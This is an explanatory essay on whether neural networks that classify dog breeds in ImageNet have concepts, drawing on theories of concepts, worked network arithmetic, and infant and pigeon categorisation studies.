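# Does a neural network that recognises a dog breed have a concept of that breed?

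## The question, and how a classifier learns a breed

The Welsh springer spaniel is a medium-sized gundog with a red and white coat. It is also label 218 of the 1,000 in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have long used to train image classifiers. An image classifier is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. It gives each photograph one label from a fixed list, and a good one will usually give label 218 to a photograph of a Welsh springer that was in none of its training photographs.

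People disagree about whether a network that recognises a dog breed has a concept of that breed, and part of the disagreement is over the word "concept". A category is a set of things that share a label, here all Welsh springers. A concept is whatever in a mind or system lets it recognise members of a category, relate the category to others and reason about it. Philosophers still argue about how much of this a system must be able to do to have the concept. But nobody doubts that a person who knows the breed has it, so it makes sense to start with the dog and what such a person knows about it.

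### The breed

The Kennel Club, which registers pedigree dogs in Britain, publishes a written standard for each breed. Its *Spaniel (Welsh Springer)* permits only a rich red and white colour. It describes a flat, silky coat and fairly small ears that hang close to the cheeks and narrow towards the tip, somewhat like a vine leaf.

Two other breeds look enough like it to be confused with it: the English springer and the Brittany, a French gundog. The Kennel Club's *Spaniel (English Springer)* gives the English springer's standard, and Showsight's *Brittany Breed Magazine* describes the Brittany's colours.

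| | Welsh springer | English springer | Brittany |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | rich red and white only | liver and white or black and white, sometimes with tan | orange and white or liver and white, sometimes tricolour |
| Height at the shoulder | about 48 cm (males) | about 51 cm | 48 to 51 cm (males) |
| Build | compact, not leggy | the longest-legged of the British land spaniels | short-backed and stocky, often with a naturally short tail |
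| Work | flushes game | finds, flushes and retrieves game | points as well as flushing and retrieving |

The magazine Horse & Hound, comparing the two springers directly, describes the Welsh dog as less leggy, more rectangular in the body and smaller in the ear. The Brittany differs most in how it works. It points, which means that it freezes to show the hunter where the bird is, and according to the Kennel Club's *Breed characteristics* this is why the word "spaniel" dropped out of its name. (ImageNet's label for it is still "Brittany spaniel".)

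Much of this never shows in a photograph. The Welsh standard also covers the dog's "kindly disposition" and the way it drives from the rear when it moves. More importantly, a breed is a line of descent, so a dog is a Welsh springer because of its parents. The Kennel Club first recognised the breed as distinct in 1902 (Welsh Springer Spaniel Club, *About the Welsh Springer Spaniel*), and breeding went on almost exclusively in Wales until the middle of the twentieth century (Westminster Kennel Club, *Welsh Springer Spaniel*). A photograph can't show a dog's parentage directly, though a red and white coat is very good evidence of it.

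Someone who grew up with one of these dogs can recognise the breed from behind, when wet, or half hidden by a sofa. They can picture one jumping a ditch. They know that it is a spaniel, that a spaniel is a dog and that a dog is an animal. They can look at a photograph of just the head and say that the forelegs have feathering and that the dog would probably enjoy chasing a pheasant out of a hedge. If they mistake a Brittany for one and a breeder corrects them, they look again, notice the short tail and do better next time.

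### What might be in a person's head

Psychologists have offered three main accounts of what people store that lets them do all this.

According to the prototype account, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s, a concept is a summary of the typical member of a category, and a new thing belongs to the category if it is close enough to that summary. This explains why people find some members of a category better examples of it than others. A breed standard has much the same form, since it describes a single dog and treats each departure as a fault "in exact proportion to its degree". But the dog it describes is an ideal rather than a typical member of the breed.

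Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed the exemplar account in 1978. In this account, people remember individual dogs and compare a new dog with them instead of with a summary. This keeps information that a summary can lose. For example, English springers come in liver and white and in black and white, and the average of those two coats is a colour that no English springer has.

Murphy and Medin argued in 1985 that similarity, whether to a summary or to remembered cases, is not enough to explain a concept. In their account, known as the theory account, a concept also includes beliefs about why a thing's features go together. For example, a Welsh springer dyed black looks less like a Welsh springer than many Irish setters do, but nobody who knows about the dye will think the dog has changed breed, because people think breed depends on descent.

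Each account may be right about part of what people do. Theories of concepts can also be grouped differently. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2026) sorts theories from philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning into four families by their mathematics, one of them based on similarity.

A much older remark happens to be about dogs. Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), was asking how a general concept can apply to particular things that we perceive. A mental picture can't do the job alone. Any picture of a triangle has to be right-angled or acute or obtuse, and the concept covers all of them. So Kant proposed that what lies behind the concept is a rule for producing pictures, which he called a schema. The concept of a dog signifies a rule by which the imagination can "delineate the figure of a four-footed animal in a general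 manner", without limiting itself to any one dog that experience has supplied. (The passage is at A141/B180 in the standard page numbering.)

Kant's rule goes from a concept to a picture, whereas a classifier goes from a picture to a label, so success at labelling doesn't show whether anything in the network could guide the drawing of a dog. Kant also thought the rule was "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul" that we would hardly ever see at work. Researchers can, by contrast, read every number in a network, though it is much harder to work out what the numbers mean.

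### The photographs and their labels

ImageNet is organised according to WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from the general to the particular. The best-known part of ImageNet is the set for a yearly competition, which has had the same 1,000 labels since 2012. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers replaced 90 of the labels with dog breeds in 2012 to test finer distinctions. They also made sure that no label is an ancestor of another in the tree. This rules out "dog", "spaniel" and "animal" as labels, because each sits above some of the breeds. The labels therefore don't indicate that a Welsh springer is more like an English springer than like a coffeepot, which is also a label.

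The network doesn't get the breed names either. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* documents a version of the data in which each photograph is labelled with a whole number, such as 217 for the English springer and 218 for the Welsh springer. People use a separate table to turn the numbers into names.

The list of labels has 118 domestic dogs, at numbers 151 to 268. The dingo, the dhole and the African hunting dog come later, after the wolves and the coyote. Russakovsky and colleagues give the number of dog breeds as 120, and other researchers have repeated the figure. It probably comes from a side competition on dog photographs, also in 2012, which ImageNet (2012) advertised as having "120 dog sub-classes". Those weren't all domestic breeds, since a page of results from the University of Tokyo shows a pug that the program misclassified as an African hunting dog.

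The photographs came from the web. The ImageNet team searched for each label in several languages, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check the results. The workers had a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and they voted on whether each picture matched the label. Hard categories took more votes than easy ones, so a Burmese cat might need five people to agree and a plain cat far fewer. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the competition's test photographs by hand, they found only five mistakes. Nobody consulted pedigrees, though, so a breed label records only that most voters thought the dog looked right.

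The result was 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 for each label, with another 150 per label held back for checking and testing.

Breeds are among the harder categories on ImageNet's list of 1,000 labels. *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization* (Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues), which presents a separate collection of dog photographs taken from ImageNet, explains why. The differences between breeds can be small, and they aren't always of the same kind. Basset hounds and bloodhounds have similar faces and different colours, while Japanese spaniels and papillons have similar colours and very different faces. Dogs of the same breed also vary in age, pose and sometimes colour, and owners clip them and put clothes on them. Many of the pictures also have people in them. ImageNet has labels for people in a few particular roles, such as "scuba diver", but no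 general label such as "man" or "woman", so a dog's owner is part of the background. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues) criticises this lack of human categories.

### From a photograph to a probability

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers that give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. A picture of 224 by 224 points, a common size, becomes 150,528 numbers. The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. The number a unit passes on is called its activation.

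In the convolutional networks that dominated image classification in the 2010s, each unit in the first layer takes in only a small patch of the picture. The network applies the same weights at every position, so weights that detect a slanting edge in one place will detect it anywhere. Units in later layers combine the results from earlier ones and respond to larger and more complicated patterns.

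To ask whether a network stores a concept, we need to distinguish its weights from its activations. The activations depend on the photograph being processed, and they change throughout the network when a spaniel is replaced with a coffeepot. The weights stay fixed after training, so they must hold whatever the network has learned about Welsh springers. A sleeping person still has the concept of a dog. Similarly, if a network has such a concept, it still has it while processing nothing.

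By the last layer but one, the network has turned the photograph into a list of numbers, often a couple of thousand long. Call this list x. For each label j, the last layer holds a list of weights of the same length, the class weight vector w_j. The score for the label is

y_j = w_j · x

The dot means that you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. (Most networks also add a constant for each label, which makes no difference to the argument.) A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

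z_j = exp(y_j) / Σ_k exp(y_k)

The sum at the bottom runs over all the labels, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose there are only three labels and x is a list of three numbers, 3, 2 and 1. The numbers measure how red and white the coat is, how low the ears hang and how long the legs are. In a real network the entries of x seldom have such clear meanings, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Label | Class weight vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
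| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welsh springer | (2, 1.5, 0) | 6 + 3 + 0 = 9.0 | 8,103 | 0.74 |
| English springer | (1, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 + 3 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 1,808 | 0.16 |
| Brittany | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | 4.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 7.0 | 1,097 | 0.10 |

The network's answer is "Welsh springer", with a probability of 0.74. This number reflects how far the Welsh springer's score is ahead of the scores for the other labels on the list. Only the gaps between the scores matter, so scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0 would give the same probabilities. The 0.74 therefore doesn't mean 74% confidence that there is a Welsh springer in the picture. Even for a photograph of a coffeepot, the network would divide a total probability of one among its three dog breeds.

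### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, so the network's first answers are no better than guesses. For each training photograph, the training program computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example, the error is −log 0.74, or about 0.30, if the dog really is a Welsh springer, and −log 0.10, or about 2.3, if it is a Brittany. The program then uses a method called backpropagation to work out, for every weight in every layer, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this process over the whole collection of photographs many times.

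For the last layer the rule is simple enough to do by hand:

new w_j = old w_j + η (t_j − z_j) x

Here t_j is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If the dog is a Welsh springer and η is 0.1, the Welsh vector goes from (2, 1.5, 0) to about (2.08, 1.55, 0.03), and the English and Brittany vectors move the opposite way. If we keep the earlier layers fixed and run the same photograph through again, the probability of "Welsh springer" rises from 0.74 to 0.83.

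The third entry of the Welsh vector, the weight on leg length, went up even though Welsh springers are less leggy than English springers. It went up only because this photograph had some leg in it, and photographs of English springers will push it back down. But suppose the third entry measured the amount of grass behind the dog, and people had happened to photograph most of their Welsh springers on lawns and most of their other dogs indoors. Then very little would push the weight down, and grass would become part of how the network identifies the breed. Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training photographs but isn't part of what the label means. The training rule reinforces shortcuts in the same way as real features of the breed, such as a vine-leaf ear, because both reduce the error.

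The error also ignores how bad a mistake is. It depends only on the probability given to the correct label, so a network that gives the rest to "English springer" has the same error as one that gives it to "coffeepot". In 2010 and 2011 the competition scored entries with a second measure that used the tree of categories, but ImageNet dropped it for 2012. If a network still treats the two springers as closely related, it learned this from the photographs.

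### What carries the information, and what the information is about

Suppose researchers find a unit deep in the network whose activation is high for photographs of Welsh springers and low for nearly everything else. The unit carries information, but that isn't enough to show that it is a concept of the breed. A unit that responded to any patch of silky red and white hair would behave in much the same way on these photographs, so the information may be about the hair rather than the breed.

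Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is what carries that content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's paper for AI researchers, argues that work on neural networks often fails to distinguish the two. Its main example is the word "feature", which sometimes means a part of the network, such as a unit that detects floppy ears, and sometimes means the floppy ears themselves. It is more useful to keep "feature" for the property of the image and to ask separately which part of the network carries it. That part might be a single unit or a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units.

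Researchers look inside the network to find the carrier, but to find out what the carrier is about, they have to vary the photographs, for instance by showing the network red and white things that aren't dogs. The essay's example is whether a vision model represents dogs or is "just representing fluffy looking things". The label on the output doesn't settle that, since people chose the label by writing "Welsh springer spaniel" next to the number 218.

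### Five questions for every case

What a network must do to count as having the concept of a breed depends partly on which account of concepts you favour. Someone who thinks that concepts are prototypes may be satisfied if the network sorts dogs well and represents similar dogs as similar. Someone who holds the theory account will want to know whether the network relies on the right features and whether it can draw any conclusions from them. Experiments on real networks test different parts of this, and it helps to ask the same five questions about each one.

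1. Does it sort new examples? A network that is right only about its training photographs may simply have memorised them.
2. Does it use the cues that make the thing what it is? Descent is out of reach for any camera, so for a breed the fair version of the question is whether the network goes by the coat, the ears and the build of the dog, or by the lawn.
3. Is there an internal part that responds to the category and affects the answer? A unit might respond to Welsh springers and make no difference to the output. One way to check is ablation, which means switching the part off and seeing what the network can no longer do.
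4. Does it relate the category to others? The labels contain no hint that a springer is a spaniel or that a spaniel is a dog.
5. Can it use what it knows for anything besides naming? A person can picture the dog, or tell you how many legs it has when the sofa hides two of them. An ordinary classifier puts out a list of scores and nothing else, so here researchers have to find some other way of getting at what it has stored, or turn to a different kind of network.

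## A small network that formed a prototype of a dog

By the early 1980s, psychologists had evidence for both the prototype account and the exemplar account. In some experiments, people sorted the average of a category more accurately than the examples they had studied, even though they had never seen the average. In others, their performance depended heavily on how close a test item was to one particular example. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) described a small neural network that can behave either way, depending on the examples it learns from. One of the paper's illustrations was a little boy who sees many different dogs.

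### Fifty distorted dogs

The network has 24 units and no layers, and every unit has a weight to every other unit, which makes 552 weights. Sixteen units represent a dog's appearance and the other eight represent its name. The appearance is a row of sixteen numbers, each +1 or −1. McClelland and Rumelhart chose the prototype dog's numbers at random, so none of them stands for an ear or a tail. They then made fifty individual dogs by giving each of the prototype's numbers a one-in-five chance of changing sign, so a dog differed from the prototype in about three numbers on average. Every dog also had its own random name.

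When a dog is presented, its pattern acts on the units from outside, and the units also act on each other through the weights until their activations settle. Then the weights change. The aim is for the other units to give each unit the same input that the dog itself gives it, so that later on a part of the pattern will bring back the rest. The rule for this, called the delta rule, has two steps:

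Δ_i = e_i − Σ_j w_ij a_j

change in w_ij = S Δ_i a_j

Here e_i is the input that unit i gets from outside, a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i, and S sets the size of the step. If Δ_i is positive, unit i is getting too little input from the other units. The weights to it from units with positive activation then go up, and those from units with negative activation go down. If Δ_i is zero, the weights to unit i don't change. This is very close to the rule for the last layer of a classifier, since both rules multiply an error by an input. But this network learns to predict each part of a dog from the other parts, while a classifier learns to predict a supplied label.

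After training on the fifty dogs, the network could fill in the prototype from part of it, and it responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it. It had no name for the prototype, because each dog had a different name.

The network may have seen the undistorted prototype during training, whereas the boy in the story never needs to meet a perfectly typical dog. Each of a dog's sixteen numbers has a one-in-five chance of being distorted, so about one dog in 36 comes out undistorted, and a set of fifty will contain one or two on average. A later simulation in the same paper is a cleaner test. It used patterns that stood for strings of five letters, and the network trained only on five strings that each differed from the prototype in one letter. Training raised its response to those five strings by 0.24 and its response to the prototype, which it had not seen, by 0.28.

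When the training strings were two letters away from the prototype, the order reversed, with 0.29 for the training strings and 0.24 for the prototype. In Whittlesea's 1983 experiments, which McClelland and Rumelhart were simulating, people also did better on such training strings than on new strings closer to the prototype. So the network finds a prototype when the examples cluster closely around it or when there are many different examples, and otherwise it does better on the examples themselves.

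### The same thing with eight features

A smaller example that you can work by hand makes it easier to see where the prototype is. It uses a Hebbian rule (named after the psychologist Donald Hebb), which is simpler than the delta rule. The rule sets the weight between two units according to how often they agree, without checking for errors.

Suppose the prototype dog has eight features, all +1. Each of the eight training dogs has a different feature flipped to −1, so the network is never trained on the prototype itself. We set the weight between each pair of units to the average product of their values across the eight dogs. For units 1 and 2, the product is −1 for the two dogs with feature 1 or feature 2 flipped, and +1 for the other six. The average is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.5 for every other pair.

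The input to a unit is the sum of the other seven values, each multiplied by 0.5.

| Pattern | Input to each flipped unit | Input to each other unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | (none flipped) | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Training dog, one feature flipped | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 | (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| New dog, two features flipped | (6 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 | (5 − 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| New dog, three features flipped | (5 − 2) × 0.5 = 1.5 | (4 − 3) × 0.5 = 0.5 |

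If each unit takes the sign of its input, every pattern in the table turns into the prototype in one step. The network therefore changes every dog it was trained on, but leaves the prototype, which was not in the training set, unchanged. This stops working when four features differ from the prototype, and with five or more the network goes to all −1 instead. The Hebbian rule can't distinguish a pattern from its opposite, because reversing every sign leaves all the products the same.

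No single weight stores the prototype of a dog. A weight of 0.5 means only that two features usually agree, and if you set one weight to zero, the network still restores the prototype from every training dog. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast this kind of storage with a local representation, which has one unit for each thing. In a network with a local representation of dogs, you could find the dog unit and switch it off. This network has no dog unit but still stores the prototype, so the lack of a dog unit in a network is not evidence that the network has stored nothing about dogs.

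People who respond well to a prototype have not necessarily stored one. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, described a model that keeps a separate record of every experience and adds up the relevant ones only when prompted. Given the name of a category, this model also produces the prototype, even though it has stored only the separate records. We can see that the eight-unit network doesn't keep separate records, because its weights are all equal and nothing in them distinguishes one training dog from another.

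### Dog, cat and bagel in one set of weights

The same weights can store a second category. Suppose the bagel prototype is +1 on the first four features and −1 on the last four, and that bagels, like the dogs, come in eight versions, each with a different feature flipped. We calculate the average products for the bagels and add them to the weights for the dogs. Two units in the same half have matching values in both prototypes, so the weight between them becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Two units in different halves have matching values for dogs but opposite values for bagels, so the weight between them becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The dog prototype now gives every unit an input of 3, and the bagel prototype gives +3 to the first four units and −3 to the last four. Each input has the same sign as the unit's value, so both prototypes are stable. The network can still correct a dog or a bagel with one wrong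 feature.

This works because the dog and the bagel agree on half their features, so neither disturbs the other. Cats are harder because they look more like dogs. McClelland and Rumelhart tested this on the 24-unit network, using dog and cat patterns that agreed in twelve of the sixteen places and a bagel pattern unrelated to both. This time each category had one name, and every number in a name or an appearance had a one-in-ten chance of flipping. After fifty rounds of one dog, one cat and one bagel, they gave the network each name, and it filled in the appearance with all sixteen signs correct. It also produced the right name from each appearance.

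According to McClelland and Rumelhart, the network can keep such similar patterns apart because the delta rule keeps correcting errors until the weights separate the dog from the cat as well as they can. When they gave the trained network a part of the pattern that was the same for both animals, it produced a blend of the two. The network also learned the three appearances when they left out the names.

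Individual dogs can share the weights too. In another simulation the boy knows a dog called Rover next door and one called Fido at his grandmother's house, and he sees other dogs in the park, which his father calls just "dog". Rover's appearance differed from the prototype in a single place. The network still filled in Rover's appearance from the name "Rover", Fido's from "Fido" and the prototype from "dog". It had developed strong weights between the one distinctive feature and the units that separate Rover's name from the general one. (Large vision networks also make units do several jobs at once, which researchers call superposition.)

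Like Kant's rule for delineating a dog, this network goes from a name to an appearance, which an ordinary classifier can't do. But the appearance here is sixteen arbitrary numbers. McClelland and Rumelhart decided in advance that all dogs would be distortions of one pattern, and they said they weren't claiming this about real dogs. They also listed the choice of patterns as an unsolved problem, since a full model would itself have to determine how to turn a real animal into numbers. The simulation therefore shows that a network can store a prototype without any part devoted to it, but not whether networks find prototypes in photographs. Researchers have since studied that question in ImageNet classifiers.

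### Infants, cats and dogs

A later group of studies compared small networks with infants, using pictures of real animals. In *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) used infants' tendency to look longer at things new to them. Each infant saw twelve photographs of either cats or dogs, two at a time, for a minute and a half in total. The researchers then showed a new cat beside a new dog and timed how long the infant looked at each.

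Infants who had been shown cats spent 65.1% of their looking time on the dog. Infants who had been shown dogs spent 50.2% of theirs on the cat, so they gave no sign of finding it new. They had still learned something from the dogs, because in another experiment infants shown dogs preferred a bird to a new dog. They could also tell one dog from another, and infants who hadn't seen either set of pictures had no preference between cats and dogs. The infants' category of dogs seemed to include cats, even though their category of cats excluded dogs.

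Each group had only twelve infants, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. But Quinn and colleagues guessed that the difference arose because the dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats. They tried two less varied sets of dogs, and infants who had looked at either set did prefer the new cat (63.4% and 65.1%).

Mareschal, Quinn and French (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, looked for a mechanism using an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. The network had ten input units, eight middle units and ten output units, so it had to represent ten numbers with eight. The ten numbers were measurements of the animals in the infants' photographs, such as leg length and nose width, and seven of them came from the head. This emphasis on the head fits earlier results with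 infants. *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants* (Quinn and Eimas, 1996) found that information from the head and face is necessary and sufficient for infants to form a category of cats that excludes dogs.

Each network trained on twelve cats or twelve dogs, and the researchers then measured how badly it reproduced a new animal. A large error corresponds to a long look from an infant, on the theory that infants look at something until they have built an accurate internal record of it. When all the networks had trained to the same standard, those that had learned cats had an average error of 0.26 for a new cat and 0.45 for a new dog. Those that had learned dogs had an average error of 0.35 for a new dog and 0.41 for a new cat, a much smaller gap.

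### Why the dogs let in the cats

Nose width shows how this happens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cats' noses averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the dogs' averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Two standard deviations either side of the average gives a range of 0.10 to 0.38 for cats and 0.13 to 0.93 for dogs, so nearly every cat's nose is within the range for dogs, but most dogs' noses are outside the range for cats. A network trained on dogs has learned to reproduce narrow noses as well as wide ones, so it reproduces a cat fairly well. A network trained only on cats has had no wide noses to learn from and reproduces them badly. On all ten measurements together, nine of the eighteen cats could be classed as dogs, but only two of the eighteen dogs could be classed as cats.

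Greater variety isn't enough by itself. If the dogs varied more than the cats but had completely different noses, each kind of animal would be unfamiliar to a network that had learned the other. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, tested this with new sets of photographs. One set had dogs of similar breeds and cats of very different breeds, so that the dogs fell inside the cats' range. In another, the dogs varied more than the cats, but the two ranges hardly overlapped. They used the networks to make predictions, then tested 24 infants on each set.

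| Photographs | Time on the new dog after cats | Time on the new cat after dogs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original set, cats inside the dogs' range | 65.1% | 50.2% |
| Dogs inside the cats' range | 56.1% (not reliably above half) | 72.7% |
| Little overlap, dogs more varied | 61.3% | 63.0% |

As the networks had predicted, the asymmetry in infants reversed with the first new set and disappeared with the second. Mareschal and colleagues had already made another successful prediction in 2000, that the original asymmetry would survive if four animals of the other kind were mixed in with eight of the main kind. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002) added another, that when infants learn the two categories in sequence, the later category interferes with the earlier one more in one order than in the other. These predictions are better evidence for the model than its fit to the 1993 result, which the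 researchers knew about when they built it.

### How far the match goes

The studies are good evidence that infants can behave as they do in this test without any prior knowledge of cats or dogs, because the range of features in the last dozen pictures is enough to produce the behaviour. The infants may still have such knowledge, and French and colleagues allowed that they might have it but not use it. Experience at home does seem to matter. Kovack-Lesh, Oakes and McMurray (2011), in *Contributions of attentional style and previous experience to 4-month-old infants' categorization*, studied 122 infants and found that learning a category of cats that excluded dogs was related to whether they had cats at home, and to how much they looked back and forth between the pictures. The autoencoders had no such experience, since they started from random weights.

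The match also doesn't show that infants and autoencoders learn in the same way. In *The importance of feature distribution and correlation*, Mermillod, Vermeulen and colleagues (2013) gave the same kind of network artificial cats and dogs whose features had the original ranges but were correlated, as in real animals, where a bigger head usually goes with longer legs. The asymmetry disappeared, because the network could now use the animals' proportions to tell cats from dogs, whichever it had been trained on. Earlier research suggests that ten-month-olds can use such correlations but four-month-olds can't yet, and another study found no asymmetry at ten months. Mermillod and colleagues concluded that the original model is a better match for older infants. It had behaved like a younger infant because the measurements had lost most of the correlations.

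French and colleagues recorded a feature as zero if the picture didn't show it, such as ear separation when only one ear was visible. In the published measurements of the original photographs, ear separation is zero for five of the eighteen dogs and none of the cats. Some of the variety among the dogs may therefore have come from the camera angle, although this wouldn't explain the difference in noses.

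The infants' categories are also quite unlike an adult's. French and colleagues asked ten adults to sort the new photographs into two groups, without saying which groups. All ten chose cats and dogs, and nobody made more than one mistake in a set of 36. By contrast, Eimas, Quinn and Cowan (1994) found, in *Development of Exclusivity in Perceptually Based Categories of Young Infants*, that the infants' category of cats included lionesses under several training procedures. An adult who has just looked at twelve very different dogs doesn't start counting cats as dogs, because what an adult means by "dog" doesn't depend on the last twelve pictures.

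## Sorting new photographs correctly: pigeons, people and networks

Researchers can use grain as a reward to train pigeons to sort photographs, then test them on hundreds of new ones. Psychologists did this decades before anyone trained a network on ImageNet. They then argued over whether the birds had learned a concept, as people now argue about networks.

### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported that five pigeons had learned to search a collection of more than 1,200 slides and pick out the photographs with people in them. Herrnstein describes the method in *Biology Can Use Trained Animals*. A hungry pigeon stood in front of a screen and a key, a small disc it could peck. Each picture stayed on the screen for about a minute. If it showed a person, or any part of one, pecking the key sometimes produced food. If it didn't, pecking produced no food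 and kept the picture on the screen longer. A session had about 40 pictures of each kind in random order.

The people in the photographs could be near or far, facing the camera or turned away, and partly hidden. Within a few weeks the pigeons were pecking fast at pictures with people and slowly or not at all at the rest, including pictures they had never seen. Herrnstein thought the pigeons did about as well as the researchers. They tended to miss people who were distant or obscured. They sometimes pecked at goats and telephone poles in the distance, and also at cars and bicycles, which don't look like people but often appear with them.

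In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) ran three more experiments with eleven pigeons. One group had to find trees in photographs, another water, and the third a particular young woman. After about 75 sessions with a pool of 500 to 700 pictures, each bird had ten test sessions, each with 80 new pictures.

| What the birds had to find | Pigeons | Pictures in the collection | Score on new pictures |
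| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trees | 4 | 1,840 | 0.853 |
| Water | 3 | 1,760 | 0.790 |
| One particular woman | 4 | 1,600 | 0.790 |

The score is the chance that the bird pecked faster at a randomly chosen picture with a tree than at one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A session with 40 pictures of each kind has 1,600 possible pairs, and a score of 0.853 means that the bird ranked about 1,365 of them correctly. The birds did no worse on new pictures than in training sessions that mixed old pictures with new ones.

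A simple detector would have misclassified some of the pictures. Most of the birds correctly rejected a stalk of celery and a vine on a cement wall, though both are green and leafy. They also rejected the woman's husband wearing her scarf. But at least three of the four birds responded wrongly to a picture of her child, who sometimes appeared with her in the pictures that earned food. When the researchers chose pictures that they themselves found hard, the accuracy of nine of the eleven pigeons fell nearly to chance.

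Herrnstein and colleagues found no feature that all the tree pictures shared and all the others lacked. They concluded that the pigeons used clusters of features, none of them necessary or sufficient, and compared this with Wittgenstein's "family resemblance". They also thought that pigeons have an inborn tendency to form some categories rather than others. That can't mean an inborn category for each thing, since the pigeons also learned to recognise one particular woman in photographs.

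In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland had made the stronger suggestion that the pigeons learned so easily because they already had the concept of a person and merely applied it to the photographs. Dittrich and Adam (2010) point out that this assumes birds see photographs much as we do, which isn't obvious. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, and their visual systems have developed separately since.

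### What a good memory can do

A pigeon could also do well in training by remembering every picture and whether it had produced food. William Vaughan and Sharon Greene tested this in 1984 with 320 pictures, divided into two groups that no category separated. They made 160 pictures positive and 160 negative at random, according to Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) in *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*. The pigeons still learned which pictures were which, and could tell the two groups apart two years later, according to Chase and Heinemann in *Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*.

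Cook and colleagues then tested how many pictures pigeons could memorise. Over more than 700 sessions, two pigeons learned whether to choose left or right for each picture in a steadily growing collection, with the correct side again assigned at random. One bird finished at 73% correct with more than 1,800 pictures. If it knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of its guesses right, then it knew the answers for about 46% of the pictures, or more than 800.

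So success on familiar pictures is no evidence of a concept. Success on new ones is better evidence, because a bird can't have memorised a picture it has never seen. But a bird that remembers hundreds of tree pictures could compare a new picture with them and respond according to the closest matches. Chase and Heinemann built a model of pigeon learning that works this way. Like Hintzman's model of human memory, it stores individual events and no summary of the category. Someone who accepts the exemplar account can therefore agree that the pigeons memorised pictures and still say that the birds have the concept of a tree.

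Greene found in 1983 that pigeons notice details that researchers overlook. She tried to teach them to peck at a scene the first time it appeared but not when it was repeated, using two photographs of each scene taken in quick succession. The birds seemed to learn this, but their performance broke down when she showed the second photograph first. They had largely been relying on tiny differences between the two photographs, not on whether they had seen the scene before.

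She also tested pigeons that had learned to find a particular person. When she added that person to backgrounds that had never led to food, the birds treated the new pictures as if the person weren't there.

Researchers at the University of Vienna reported a different result in 2001 from the same kind of test with four pigeons. Two of the birds got food for pecking at pictures with people and two for pecking at pictures without them. All four sorted new photographs well. The researchers then moved people onto backgrounds that the birds knew from pictures without people. The two birds trained to peck at people still did so, even when the person was new and the background had never earned them food. The other two responded about halfway between their usual responses to the two kinds of picture.

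The same pigeons also used memory. The researchers cut familiar pictures into 256 small squares and shuffled them, leaving hardly a whole face or hand, and the birds could still sort most of them. They did much worse with shuffled versions of pictures they hadn't seen before. Apparently they recognised a familiar picture from small patches of colour, but needed something more like a person to classify a new one. The Vienna study had only two birds in each group, so it doesn't overturn Greene's result. But the two studies do show that pigeons can score well on new pictures by using mostly the person or mostly the background. Even a bird that responds to the right object may use little of it. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons probably reduce a complex category to a few visual features.

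### Networks memorise too

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, repeated with networks what Vaughan and Greene had done with pigeons. They gave each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs one of the 1,000 labels at random and kept that label fixed throughout training. About 1,280 photographs would have the label "Welsh springer spaniel". Roughly 150 of those would show dogs of some breed, and only one or two would show Welsh springers.

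They trained the same kind of network, Inception V3, on the true labels and on the random ones. The figures below come from training without any of the usual methods for discouraging memorisation.

| Labels | Correct on training photographs | Correct on new photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing would get 0.1% of new photographs right, so the second network had learned nothing that helped it to label them. Yet the two networks did almost equally well on the training photographs. With the usual methods switched on, the network trained on true labels got 77.84% of new photographs right. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the networks could even memorise labels for random noise.

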